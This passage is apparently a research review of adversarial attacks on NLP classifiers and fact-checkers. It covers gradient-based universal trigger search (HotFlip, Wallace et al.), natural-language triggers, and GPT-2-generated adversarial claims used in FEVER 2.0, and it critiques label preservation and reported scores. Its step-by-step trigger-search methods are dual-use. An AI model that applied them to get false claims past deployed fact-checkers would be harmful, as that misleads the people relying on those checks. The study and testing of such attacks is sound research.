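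The estimate is possible because a classifier represents each token by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The loss is low when the classifier gives a chosen label a high probability. The backward pass computes the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss changes as each number in the embedding changes. If the program replaces token $a$ with word $w$, the embedding moves from $e_a$ to $e_w$, and the estimated change in the loss is

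$$(e_w - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_a} \mathcal{L}$$

HotFlip looks for swaps that raise the loss for the correct label on one text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted the estimate to find a single trigger $t$ that lowers the loss for the target label $\tilde{y}$ across a whole dataset:

$$\arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x)) \right]$$

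Here $f(t; x)$ is the classifier's output when the trigger stands in front of input $x$. For a one-word trigger, the program does the following:

1. It puts a neutral word, such as "the", in front of every input in a batch. All the inputs have the same original label.
2. It runs the classifier and averages the gradient for that word's embedding over the batch.
3. It estimates the change in the loss for every word in the vocabulary.
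4. It tries the best candidates in the classifier itself and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Wallace and colleagues tried 40 candidates in their inference experiments.
5. It repeats the process from the new word until the trigger stops changing.

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to answer REFUTES for supported claims about the Halden Bridge. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding have two numbers, with the neutral word at (0, 0). One claim gives the gradient (3, −2) and another gives (1, 0), so the average is (2, −1). The estimates for three invented candidates are:

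| Word | Embedding | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| not | (−1, 1) | 2 × (−1) − 1 × 1 = −3 |
| every | (−0.5, 0.2) | 2 × (−0.5) − 1 × 0.2 = −1.2 |
| area | (0.1, 0.3) | 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1 |

"Not" has the lowest score, so it ranks first. The formula assumes that the loss changes in a straight line, which is reasonable only for small moves, and the embedding of "not" may be far from that of the neutral word. If the loss started at 2, for example, it could not fall by 3, because this kind of loss is never negative. The program therefore tests the best candidates in the classifier before choosing one.

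Ebrahimi and colleagues had already warned that swapping words is more likely to change a text's meaning than swapping characters. People classified their character-level examples almost as accurately as the originals (85.71% against 87.49%), but swapping "good" for "bad" changes a review's correct label. When the researchers allowed only swaps between closely related words of the same part of speech, the attack succeeded on just 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got right.

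### How many of the flips are errors?

Wallace and colleagues tested their triggers on SNLI, a dataset of premise and hypothesis pairs labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction. They searched for triggers with two classifiers, kept a third out of the search, and put one word in front of each hypothesis. The trigger "championship" cut the three classifiers' average accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The average across the five best triggers was 0.64%.

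These figures count an answer as correct only if it matches the pair's original label. For one of the classifiers, Wallace and colleagues also report which labels it chose for the entailment pairs:

| Trigger | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no trigger) | 89.5% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| nobody | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| never | 1.1% | 3.0% | 95.9% |
| sad | 0.5% | 94.2% | 5.3% |
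| scared | 0.7% | 94.3% | 5.0% |
| championship | 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.5% |

Many of these new answers look right. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, give an example whose premise describes a woman buying food from a street vendor. With the trigger "nobody" added, the hypothesis is "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". This is ungrammatical, but the most likely reading is that nobody makes a purchase, which contradicts the premise. If the trigger were "sad" instead, the hypothesis would suggest that the woman is sad, and the right answer would be "neutral" because the premise does not mention her mood. A classifier that understood every sentence perfectly could therefore also score close to zero on this test.

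Adding almost any content to a hypothesis can break entailment, because everything in the hypothesis has to follow from the premise. Verma and Agarwal put randomly chosen words in front of hypotheses and tested ELECTRA, a newer classifier, on them. Accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 90.23% to 71.20%, while accuracy on neutral pairs fell by less than three points and accuracy on contradictions did not fall. Most of the entailment predictions that changed became neutral, as one would expect if the random words had added something the premise did not support. Universal triggers reduced entailment accuracy much further, to 25.78%, even though the search that found them had used a different classifier.

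There is also good evidence that the classifiers make real mistakes. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word in SNLI is associated with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\, p(l)}$$

A word that appears equally often with every label scores zero. Verma and Agarwal found that 96% of the examples containing "nobody" are contradictions. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.96 / 0.333 = 2.88, and the score is about 1.06. In Wallace and colleagues' ranking, which smooths the counts for rare words, "nobody" is the word in SNLI most strongly associated with contradiction. "Cats" and "zombies" are also near the top.

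The researchers then skipped the gradient search and used words strongly associated with contradiction. "No", "tv" and "naked" reduced one classifier's entailment accuracy to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. "Tv" doesn't deny anything, so it's hard to see how it could make a hypothesis false. Verma and Agarwal give a clearer example. They put "cats" in front of a neutral hypothesis about a person kicking, and ELECTRA's prediction changed to contradiction. The premise describes a youth with a football and doesn't mention cats, so the classifier was probably relying on the association between "cats" and contradictions in its training data.

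With negations, the two explanations are hard to separate. "Nobody" is common in SNLI's contradictions partly because it is a natural way to contradict someone, so a classifier that relies on word counts and one that uses the sentence's meaning will often give the same answer. Testing the trigger on another classifier doesn't separate them either. The classifier that Wallace and colleagues did not use in their search was just as vulnerable to the entailment triggers as the other two. It may have learned the same bias from SNLI, or it may have responded correctly to the meaning of "nobody".

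Contradictions were much harder to attack. The best triggers lowered accuracy on them by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the classifier. Wallace and colleagues suspect that classifiers tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase that overlap for every pair. Another reason is probably that adding one word to a false sentence seldom makes it true.

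To protect the label in their sentiment experiments, Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using a list of sentiment words, since otherwise it could return "amazing" as a trigger for negative reviews. The resulting trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Although the phrase is clearly not normal English, it expresses no opinion, so a reader would still call the reviews positive, and the classifier's new answers are errors.

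### Adding a similarity loss

Atanasova and colleagues encountered the label problem when they used the gradient search on a FEVER fact-checker. "None" was a common trigger for changing the prediction from SUPPORTS to REFUTES, but they point out that putting "none" in front of a supported claim makes it a claim that the evidence does refute. Banning a list of sentiment words would not help here, because the words that can reverse a factual claim depend on the claim and the evidence.

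Their solution was a second loss from a model trained to score how close two sentences are in meaning, where 5 is the highest score. This loss is low when the claim with the trigger is close in meaning to the claim without it. The search then minimises a weighted sum, with the weights Atanasova and colleagues give in their appendix:

$$\arg\min_{w} \; 0.6\,(e_w - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_a} \mathcal{L} \; + \; 0.4\,(o_w - o_a)^\top \nabla_{o_a} \mathcal{L}'$$

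$\mathcal{L}'$ is the similarity loss, and $o_w$ is the embedding of word $w$ in the similarity model. Suppose the similarity terms for the three words in the earlier example are +4, +0.5 and 0:

| Word | Classifier term | Similarity term | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −3 | +4 | −1.80 + 1.60 = −0.20 |
| every | −1.2 | +0.5 | −0.72 + 0.20 = −0.52 |
| area | −0.1 | 0 | −0.06 + 0 = −0.06 |

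"Every" is now the best choice. "Not" has the strongest effect on the classifier but changes the meaning too much, while "area" preserves the meaning but hardly affects the classifier.

Atanasova and colleagues ran both versions of the search for every pair of labels. The table shows the classifier's F1, averaged over the ten best triggers for each pair, and the similarity between the claims with and without a trigger:

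| Original label → target label | F1, no trigger | F1, plain search | F1, with similarity loss | Similarity, plain search | Similarity, with similarity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS → REFUTES | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 | 4.27 | 4.63 |
| SUPPORTS → NOT ENOUGH INFO | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| REFUTES → SUPPORTS | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| REFUTES → NOT ENOUGH INFO | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 | 4.80 | 4.86 |
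| NOT ENOUGH INFO → REFUTES | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 | 4.38 | 4.89 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO → SUPPORTS | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
| All | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 | 4.59 | 4.79 |

With the plain search, more than half of the total drop in F1 comes from the SUPPORTS to REFUTES row, where a negation is most likely to make the classifier's new answer correct. Atanasova and colleagues also suspect that the best triggers succeed partly by reversing the claim's meaning. For the other five label pairs, the plain search lowers F1 by an average of 0.14, and the search with the similarity loss lowers it by about 0.08. As on SNLI, it is hard to push a classifier towards the label for claims that follow from the evidence. With the similarity loss, triggers meant to turn NOT ENOUGH INFO into SUPPORTS do not lower F1 at all.

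The similarity loss also removed most of the negations. Eight of the plain search's 18 best triggers, three for each pair of labels, were negation words. With the similarity loss, there was only one according to the paper's text, but its appendix lists two, "never" and "didn" (the first part of "didn't"). "Never" was still about as damaging as any trigger from the plain search. It reduced F1 to 0.048, far below the average of 0.702 for SUPPORTS to REFUTES triggers.

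Counting negations also misses other words that change the truth of a claim. The strongest trigger from the plain search was "only", which reduced F1 to 0.014. If "only" is added to the front of the supported claim "The Halden Bridge carries road traffic across the River Arne", the claim means that no other bridge does so. The evidence has no information about other bridges, so the true label becomes NOT ENOUGH INFO. A classifier that answers REFUTES is wrong, but the attacker intended the claim to remain supported, and it no longer is.

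Similarity doesn't reliably show whether the label is preserved, because the similarity model doesn't take the evidence as input. Changing one digit of a year barely alters a claim's meaning, but it can turn a supported claim into a refuted one. According to the abstract and introduction, the second loss comes from a natural language inference model, but the method section uses the similarity model.

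An entailment loss would come closer to preserving the label, but the direction of entailment it should enforce depends on that label. If the evidence supports the original claim and the original claim entails the new one, the evidence supports the new one too. But a refuted claim can entail a true one. "The Halden Bridge opened in 1950" is false, but it entails "The Halden Bridge opened after 1900", which is true. To ensure that the new claim is also refuted, it must entail the original.

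Both versions of the search score a word by its effect when added to the front of an existing claim. But GPT-2 writes a new claim around the word, and a negation in that claim doesn't have to reverse the label, as in the earlier example that the Halden Bridge had not yet opened in 1930. The similarity loss may therefore discard words that a good generator could have used without changing the true label.

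### Triggers that read naturally

A trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) searched for triggers that look more like ordinary English. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress text into a list of numbers and rebuild it. An extra part of the network turns random numbers into such a list, which lets it write new phrases. The program changes the random numbers in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, rather than choosing words one at a time. It keeps the numbers close to their starting point because moving too far produces unnatural text.

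The researchers ran this search from 256 random starting points and chose the trigger with the lowest score

$$m_1 + 0.05\, m_2$$

where $m_1$ is the classifier's accuracy with the trigger in place and $m_2$ is how improbable GPT-2 finds the trigger, averaged over its tokens. This choice cost little in attack strength. For one set of triggers aimed at negative reviews, ignoring $m_2$ would have lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 8.55% to 7.68%. Across the 256 candidates, there was almost no correlation between accuracy and GPT-2's score. An attacker who generates enough triggers can therefore find one that is both fairly fluent and effective.

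Song, Yu and colleagues paid crowd workers to compare triggers from their autoencoder with triggers from Wallace and colleagues' older method. The workers found the autoencoder's trigger more natural in 77.78% of comparisons, and in 61.16% when each trigger was attached to a normal text. When workers judged one text at a time, they rated 44.27% of texts with an autoencoder trigger as natural, compared with 22.84% for the older method and 83.11% for real text.

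The sentiment triggers contain none of the words that Wallace and colleagues excluded. The trigger "combined energy efficiency" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 19.96%. The phrase may sound mildly positive, but it doesn't praise a film, so most of the changed predictions are probably errors.

Triggers also changed the true label on SNLI. Adding "he was jailed" to the start of the hypothesis reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.76% to 0.06%. If the premise describes a woman buying food, a hypothesis that starts with "he was jailed" no longer follows from it, so the classifier is right to drop the entailment label. The gradient search also made little difference on these pairs, since the most damaging of 256 random five-word strings reduced accuracy to 0%. On positive reviews, the best random string of that length left accuracy at 47.19%, while Wallace and colleagues'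 gradient search reduced it to 10.67%. This suggests that the entailment result reflects how easily an added phrase breaks entailment, whereas the gradient search found something more specific in the sentiment classifier.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) went back to choosing individual words but added two filters for sentiment triggers. The first keeps only words that fit a common sequence of parts of speech, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun. The second lowers the score of phrases with a high perplexity under GPT-2. The program also keeps several partial phrases at each step. The best triggers reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 0.91 to 0.04, and on negative reviews from 0.89 to 0.12.

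One trigger for positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which is grammatical and easy to understand but also strongly negative. A review that praises a film after opening with this phrase contradicts itself, and a reader could reasonably call it negative. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words to prevent this, but Arockiaraj and colleagues did not. Their version of the older method, also without the ban, returned "sucks lifeless lifeless". Even "bad bad bad", which the researchers made up themselves, reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 0.38.

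The filters make the phrase more fluent, but they may also make the label less certain. A reader can ignore "zoning tapping fiennes" as noise and judge the rest of the review. "Irredeemably disgusting garbage" reads like part of the review, so the reader has to weigh it against the praise that follows. Accuracy of 0.04 shows that the classifier gives the opening phrase a lot of weight. To find out how often the resulting predictions are wrong, people would have to relabel the reviews with the trigger in place.

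This also affects what retraining achieves. Arockiaraj and colleagues repeatedly searched for new triggers, added them to the start of training reviews, and retrained the classifier on those reviews. After 100 rounds, accuracy on negative reviews under attack had risen to 0.48, from 0.12 according to the abstract or 0.03 according to the detailed results. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.84. If the original labels are still correct, the retrained classifier is wrong on more than half of the attacked reviews. Part of the improvement may come from the classifier learning to give less weight to praise at the start of a review.

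Verma and Agarwal had more success restoring accuracy on SNLI. They trained ELECTRA further on 6,000 pairs, half of them with triggers, and its accuracy on entailment pairs with triggers rose from 25.78% to 90.13%. However, they counted entailment as the correct answer for "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". If careful readers would call that sentence a contradiction, the training has taught ELECTRA to ignore a word that it had handled correctly before.

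## How has GPT-2 been used to write adversarial claims?

A program that puts a trigger in front of an existing claim usually produces an ungrammatical sentence. A language model can instead write a new claim with the required word inside it. Niewiński and colleagues, at Samsung's research institute in Poland, did this in 2019 with a modified GPT-2 called GEM (Generative Enhanced Model). GEM writes claims without an intended label, so people have to read and label every claim afterwards, and the attacker can't control which labels come out. Atanasova and colleagues chose the label first and had GPT-2 write a claim to fit it, but many of the resulting claims deserve a different label.

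### How GEM uses required words

GPT-2 takes one input, the text so far. GEM also takes a list of required words, which Niewiński and colleagues call target words. A second encoder, a network that turns text into lists of numbers for the rest of the model to consult, reads this list. To predict the next token, GEM consults three sets of numbers joined end to end:

$$h^{\text{context}}_1, \ldots, h^{\text{context}}_n;\; h^{\text{words}}_1, \ldots, h^{\text{words}}_m;\; h^{\text{claim}}_1, \ldots, h^{\text{claim}}_k$$

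The first set represents the context, the second the required words, and the third the part of the claim that GEM has already written. GPT-2 can treat the context and its own output as one continuous text, but GEM has to distinguish between its inputs, or it would treat the required words as a sentence to continue. The new encoder therefore has its own randomly initialized weights, and GEM adds a learned marker to every context token. The other parts start from GPT-2's weights. GEM is 1.7 to 1.9 times as large as the version of GPT-2 it was built on.

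The training text came from Wikipedia and held 30 million sentences. For each training example, the program does the following:

1. It picks a sentence at random and uses the sentences before it as context.
2. It copies between 20% and 60% of the sentence's words into the list of required words.
3. It may add a few random words that the sentence does not contain, up to 10%.
4. It trains GEM to predict the chosen sentence and the sentences after it.

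For the sentence about the Halden Bridge, the list might be "opened", "carries", "lanes", "traffic", "Arne" and "violin". GEM has to learn to build a sentence from the first five and leave out "violin". Niewiński and colleagues added this noise so that GEM would not copy everything on the list.

GPT-2's most probable next token matched the real Wikipedia text 37% of the time without further training and 43% after fine-tuning on the same articles. GEM's accuracy on this measure began at 3%, reached 47% after one pass through the data, and finished at 53%.

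The researchers estimate that GEM predicts 93% of the tokens in the first sentence, the one the required words come from. A training example has about five sentences to predict. If GEM does no better than fine-tuned GPT-2 on the last four, its accuracy $a$ on the first sentence follows from

$$\frac{a + 4 \times 43}{5} = 53$$

The estimate is probably too high, because the required words also give GEM information about the sentences that follow. For example, if accuracy on those sentences rose from 43% to 46%, the estimate for the first sentence would be 81%.

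This accuracy shows that GEM uses the required words well, but it does not measure whether GEM's sentences are true. In one demonstration, the context described railway stations in a Polish province and the required words included "Portugal". GEM wrote a fluent but false sentence calling the Polish city of Bydgoszcz "a medium-sized city in Portugal".

### Mixing two Wikipedia articles

Niewiński and colleagues wanted claims that a fact-checker could not verify from a single sentence. Their program picks a random Wikipedia article, then a second article that the first links to in its opening five sentences. It skips second articles whose titles share a word with the first article's. It also skips those whose titles are identical to the link text, probably because a fact-checker could then find them too easily.

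The required words come from the second sentence of the second article. The context mixes sentences from both articles, but leaves out that sentence and any sentence that links to the second article. The program then adds the title of the first article, and GEM continues from there. Each claim is therefore about the first article's subject but contains words from the second article.

For example, the program paired the article on Joseph Cao, a former member of the US Congress, with the article on the Republican Party. The required words were "party", "named", "dominant", "value" and "during". GEM wrote that Cao was elected in 2009 and had named several prominent Republicans as "dominant value players" during his time in the House. The sentence is grammatical, but the meaning of "dominant value players" is unclear. Another claim described the remote desktop program Remmina as software for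 Windows that must run on Linux.

A filter then discards claims that are very short or very long, claims that nearly repeat the first sentence of the first article, and claims with words that appear nowhere in Wikipedia. It also discards any claim with a number or date that is not in the first article, which removes many invented dates. The filter can't check a claim's label because GEM has no intended label.

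Two linguists read the claims and labelled 72.6% of them REFUTES, 13.7% NOT ENOUGH INFO and 4.3% SUPPORTS. The other 9.4% contained language errors. Niewiński and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 tends to make factual errors and that mixing articles makes this worse.

The length of the claims is probably another reason. A claim is supported only if the evidence supports every part of it, while a single contradicted part is enough to refute it. If a claim makes three assertions, each with an independent 40% chance of being supported, the whole claim has a 6.4% chance of being supported (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

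The linguists gave the same label to 58.5% of the claims when they worked independently. This is weak agreement because one label was so common. If each linguist had used the four categories in the proportions above but assigned them at random, they would have agreed on

$$0.726^2 + 0.137^2 + 0.043^2 + 0.094^2 \approx 0.56$$

or 56% of the claims. The estimate is rough, since each linguist's own proportions may have been more even, which would make agreement by chance less likely. But it suggests that many of GEM's claims had no clear true label. The phrase "dominant value players" shows why, because a reader can't check a claim without knowing what it means.

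### GEM's score in FEVER 2.0

Niewiński and colleagues built GEM for FEVER 2.0, a competition in which some teams built fact-checkers and others, called breakers, tried to fool them. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules and results. Breakers could submit up to 1,000 claims, balanced across the three labels, to attack eight fact-checkers. They had only black-box access, but while preparing their claims they could test samples of 50 twice a day and see how each fact-checker scored.

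The competition used the FEVER score, which is stricter than accuracy. For a SUPPORTS or REFUTES claim, a fact-checker earns credit only if it gives the right label and returns the evidence for it. For a NOT ENOUGH INFO claim, it needs only the right label.

A breaker could easily lower the FEVER score by submitting nonsense or claims with the wrong label. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* had therefore argued that people should check adversarial claims and that the scores should take their judgements into account. The organisers of FEVER 2.0 did this with three measures. The correct rate is the share of claims that are grammatical, have the right label and follow the competition's guidelines. Raw potency is the average amount by which the fact-checkers fall short of a perfect FEVER score. Potency is the product of the two:

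$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a \times \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \left(1 - f_{s,a}\right)$$

Here $c_a$ is the correct rate of breaker $a$, $S$ is the set of fact-checkers, and $f_{s,a}$ is the FEVER score of fact-checker $s$ on the breaker's claims. The GEM team, which competed as TMLab, had a correct rate of 84.81% and a raw potency of 78.80%. Its potency was therefore 0.8481 × 0.7880 = 66.83%, the highest in the competition. For the other entries in the table below, raw potency was calculated by dividing potency by correct rate.

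| Breaker | Correct rate | Raw potency | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab (GEM and hand-written claims) | 84.81% | 78.80% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP | 81.44% | 68.5% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.71% | 79.6% | 51.54% |
| Rule-based baseline | 82.33% | 60.3% | 49.68% |

The team NbAuzDrLqg wrote most of its claims by hand. Its raw potency was slightly higher than TMLab's, but it finished behind TMLab because the organisers rejected more than a third of its claims. Another team, Papelo, had a potency of 64.79% but did not qualify because it submitted only NOT ENOUGH INFO claims.

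Raw potency also makes attacks look stronger than they are, because it compares the fact-checkers' scores with a perfect score rather than their usual one. On the ordinary FEVER test set, the eight fact-checkers had an average FEVER score of 58.3%, so ordinary claims would have a raw potency of about 42%.

### How much of the score belongs to GEM?

TMLab submitted 155 claims. GEM generated 104 of them, and people wrote the other 51 because GEM had produced so few supported claims. The human writers used double negatives, comparisons, calculations and wordplay. One claim says that there is a fashion house "with a word meaning 'sweet' in its name". The potency score of 66.83% is for this mixed submission, not for GEM alone.

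Thorne and colleagues also broke down the results by type of attack, counting only claims that the organisers had accepted as correct. These are some of the averages across the eight fact-checkers:

| Type of claim | FEVER score | Label accuracy | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab: written by GEM | 38.07% | 40.63% | 44 |
| TMLab: paraphrases | 0% | 43.06% | 9 |
| CUNLP: combining facts from several articles | 31.54% | 51.64% | 130 |
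| CUNLP: rewritten dates | 27.53% | 34.18% | 94 |
| CUNLP: replaced words | 28.87% | 29.08% | 71 |
| NbAuzDrLqg: comparing sizes of regions | 0% | 16.12% | 38 |

GEM's claims had a raw potency of 61.93% (100% − 38.07%), well below the 78.80% for the whole submission. They lowered the FEVER score by about 20 points compared with ordinary claims, but six of the ten attack types in the full breakdown lowered it more. These results don't support Niewiński and colleagues' conclusion that GEM's claims appeared to be the hardest in the competition.

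The gap between 61.93% and 78.80% must come from the rest of the submission, and we can work out how from the published percentages. The correct rate of 84.81% fits a test set of 79 claims, about half the submission, of which the organisers accepted 67. Eight fact-checkers would then have made 632 attempts, and a raw potency of 78.80% means that 134 succeeded. The 44 accepted GEM claims account for 352 of the attempts, and 38.07% of 352 is also 134. If this reconstruction is right, the fact-checkers earned no credit on the other 35 claims, which were either written by people or rejected by the organisers.

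Liu and colleagues say in their survey that GPT-2's mixed-fact claims caused FEVER scores of zero. But according to the organisers' breakdown, the zero scores came from TMLab's paraphrases, which Niewiński and colleagues list among their hand-written examples. The writers had reworded Wikipedia sentences using phrases from unrelated articles. Fact-checking systems often labelled these claims correctly but never found the right evidence.

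Fact-checkers failed differently on GEM's claims. The FEVER score was only 2.56 points below the label accuracy, so most failures came from choosing the wrong label. Thorne and colleagues explain that classifying these claims correctly requires combining information from several Wikipedia pages. A fact-checker that misses the second page will probably answer NOT ENOUGH INFO, although most of GEM's claims are labelled REFUTES.

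### Writing a claim around a universal trigger

Atanasova and colleagues gave the attacked classifier the evidence, so their test did not involve searching for it. They had two sets of universal triggers, one from the plain gradient search and one from the search with the added similarity loss.

The generator is the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and training took about 31 hours for each label's copy. Each training line has the same three fields as the earlier Halden Bridge example (required words, evidence, claim), but the first field holds one word from the claim and four random words from the vocabulary. For the claim "The Halden Bridge carries road traffic", the field might contain "maple, carries, sudden, violin, under". GPT-2 learns to use one of the words in the claim and ignore the others. GEM's training lists contain much less noise because GEM needs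 several words to bring material from the second article into the claim, while this generator only has to fit in one trigger.

The program fills the first field with five triggers and adds the evidence, and GPT-2 then writes a claim for the attack. The program checks that the claim contains a trigger and uses an inference model trained on SNLI to check that it has the intended label.

The three strongest triggers that the similarity search found for turning NOT ENOUGH INFO into SUPPORTS were "of", "is" and "A". Many ordinary English sentences contain at least one of these words, so finding one in the trigger check is only weak evidence that the trigger shaped the claim.

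One of the good claims is based on evidence that Jacobus Henricus van 't Hoff received the first Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1901. The triggers were "later", "already", "quite", "altern" and "whereas", and the intended label was SUPPORTS. GPT-2 wrote "Henricus Van't Hoff was already awarded the Nobel Prize". "Already" sounds slightly odd without a date, but the evidence clearly supports the claim. The attacked classifier misclassified it, so the claim meets all three requirements for an adversarial example. GPT-2 also left out "altern", which is only part of a word.

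GPT-2 wrote a much poorer claim from the evidence that Uganda is in the African Great Lakes region. One of the triggers was "against", and the claim was "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", with the intended label REFUTES. The sentence is grammatical, but it isn't clear how a country could be against a region it belongs to. The evidence does not mention Uganda's attitude towards anything, so NOT ENOUGH INFO would be a better label, and the classifier was arguably right if it chose that label.

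The example in the paper's overview diagram has a less obvious problem. The source text says experts have linked dissociative disorders to disruptions in memory caused by trauma or stress. Atanasova and colleagues show GPT-2 using the trigger "during" to write a claim that is supposed to remain supported by this text. But the new claim links the disorders to disrupted brain activity during trauma, and the source does not mention brain activity. A reader could easily miss the error because the claim reads well and repeats most of the source's words.

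### How many claims kept the intended label?

Atanasova and colleagues generated 156 claims with each set of triggers, 52 for each intended label. Two annotators then gave every claim a true label and a quality score from 1 to 5. When they disagreed about the label, a third, expert annotator chose one.

They often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.38 for the label and 0.54 for quality. As with GEM's claims, the correct label was often unclear.

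The F1 against the intended labels was 0.589 overall, 0.566 for the plain triggers, and 0.607 for the triggers from the similarity search. F1 is not the same as accuracy, but these scores suggest that roughly four in ten claims did not have the intended label.

The paper's results for the attacked classifier give the number of claims with each label. These numbers differ from the 52 per label that the researchers generated:

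| Label | Plain triggers: claims | F1 | Quality | Similarity triggers: claims | F1 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | 39 | 0.486 | 4.79 | 67 | 0.617 | 4.77 |
| REFUTES | 32 | 0.494 | 4.70 | 28 | 0.642 | 4.68 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | 85 | 0.621 | 3.98 | 61 | 0.647 | 4.44 |
| All | 156 | 0.534 | 4.33 | 156 | 0.635 | 4.63 |

The paper does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the table counts the annotators' labels. If so, at least 33 of the 156 claims with plain triggers changed label, because SUPPORTS lost 13 claims and REFUTES lost 20. The minimum for the similarity triggers is 24. The true numbers are probably higher, since a claim that moved from SUPPORTS to REFUTES would cancel out one that moved the other way.

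The two sets of triggers seem to affect the labels differently. Claims with plain triggers often became NOT ENOUGH INFO, perhaps because words such as "only" and "nobody" add details that the evidence doesn't mention. The similarity search found more neutral words, such as "also" and "about". GPT-2 can use these in a sentence that closely follows the evidence, and such a sentence is likely to be supported whatever label the attacker wanted.

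The number of REFUTES claims fell with both sets of triggers, whereas most of GEM's claims were REFUTES. The inputs probably explain this difference. GEM has to attach words from one article to the subject of another, which easily produces a false statement. The trigger generator receives the evidence as input and has to add only one extra word, so its claims can easily stay too close to the evidence to contradict it.

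The quality scores are high, and higher for the similarity triggers, but some of that improvement comes from a change in the mix of labels. NOT ENOUGH INFO claims had the lowest quality in both sets, and the similarity triggers produced fewer of them. If quality within each label had stayed the same, that change would have raised the average from 4.33 to 4.46.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (Wright, 2022), a thesis by one of the paper's three authors, describes the method's claims as coherent and says that they don't trivially flip the original label. The quality scores support the description of the claims as coherent. The Nobel Prize claim and many others also avoid trivially flipping the label, but an F1 of 0.607 is too low for an attacker to rely on a claim having the intended label.

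### Choosing the label before or after

| | GEM | Trigger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Required words | 20–60% of a sentence from a linked article | Five triggers, at least one of which must appear |
| How the claim gets its label | People assign it afterwards | The attacker chooses it, and an inference model checks it |
| Access to the attacked system | Black-box | White-box, to find the triggers |
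| Part of fact-checking attacked | Search and inference | Inference only |
| Work people must do for each claim | Label it and find the evidence | None to generate it, but labelling to evaluate it |

GEM received only the context and the required words as input, so TMLab could not set it to generate more supported claims. Atanasova and colleagues write that GEM also received the intended label, but the GEM paper doesn't describe such an input.

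Labelling claims afterwards takes a lot of work when the wanted label is rare. At GEM's rate of 4.3%, an attacker who wanted 52 supported claims would need about 1,200 claims labelled. With the similarity triggers, the trigger generator produced 67 supported claims out of 156, if the counts above are the annotators' labels. Someone would still have to read the claims to identify the supported ones.

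Atanasova and colleagues present their method as fully automatic, unlike earlier methods that needed rules or manual work. It does generate claims automatically, but its automatic filter did not reliably provide the correct labels a researcher needs to measure the classifier's errors. An attacker who only wants to get false statements past a fact-checker may not mind if some of the claims fail.

The researchers also ran their classifier on FEVER 2.0 claims, which came from several breakers, including TMLab. They report a macro F1 of 0.600 for their own claims and 0.644 for the FEVER 2.0 claims, but then write that the FEVER 2.0 claims caused the larger drop. The numbers may be in the wrong order, or the sentence may be wrong. The difference is small either way, so the comparison doesn't show that one approach is clearly stronger.

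### Did the triggers cause the drop?

The attacked classifier had a macro F1 of 0.866 on the original FEVER claims, 0.534 on claims with plain triggers and 0.635 on claims with similarity triggers. The paper reports a drop of about 38% for plain triggers, which matches these scores. It reports a drop of 23.8% for similarity triggers, but a fall from 0.866 to 0.635 is 26.7%. The 23.8% figure also appears in the paper's introduction, and Wright repeats it in his thesis.

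The cause of these drops is harder to identify. People wrote the original claims, while GPT-2 generated the new ones. The new claims contain triggers, but they may also be vaguer, stranger or closer to the evidence than the claims the classifier was trained on. Any of these differences could cause more errors.

A control group would have separated the two effects. The researchers could have given GPT-2 five random words instead of five triggers, applied the same filter, and had the same annotators label the claims. They would not have needed to train a new model, because GPT-2 had already seen random words in that field during training. The main extra work would have been labelling another 156 claims.

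If the classifier scored 0.65 on such claims, its score of 0.635 with the similarity triggers would mean that the triggers contributed almost nothing and that nearly all of the drop came from using generated text. If it scored 0.85, the triggers would be responsible for most of the drop. The published results are compatible with both.

There is some evidence that the triggers matter. F1 was about 0.10 lower on claims with plain triggers than on claims with similarity triggers, although GPT-2 wrote both sets in the same way. Plain triggers also did more damage when added to the front of existing claims. But the two sets of generated claims also differ in quality and in their mix of labels, so the trigger words may not explain the whole gap.

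Other results suggest that the generated text itself contributes to the classifier's errors. Putting similarity triggers in front of existing claims lowered the average F1 only to 0.763, but F1 was 0.635 on claims that GPT-2 wrote with such triggers. The comparison isn't exact because the tests used different claims, and the labels of the generated ones are less certain. Still, a word like "of" had almost no effect in front of an existing claim, so its presence in a generated claim is unlikely to explain why the classifier misclassified that claim.

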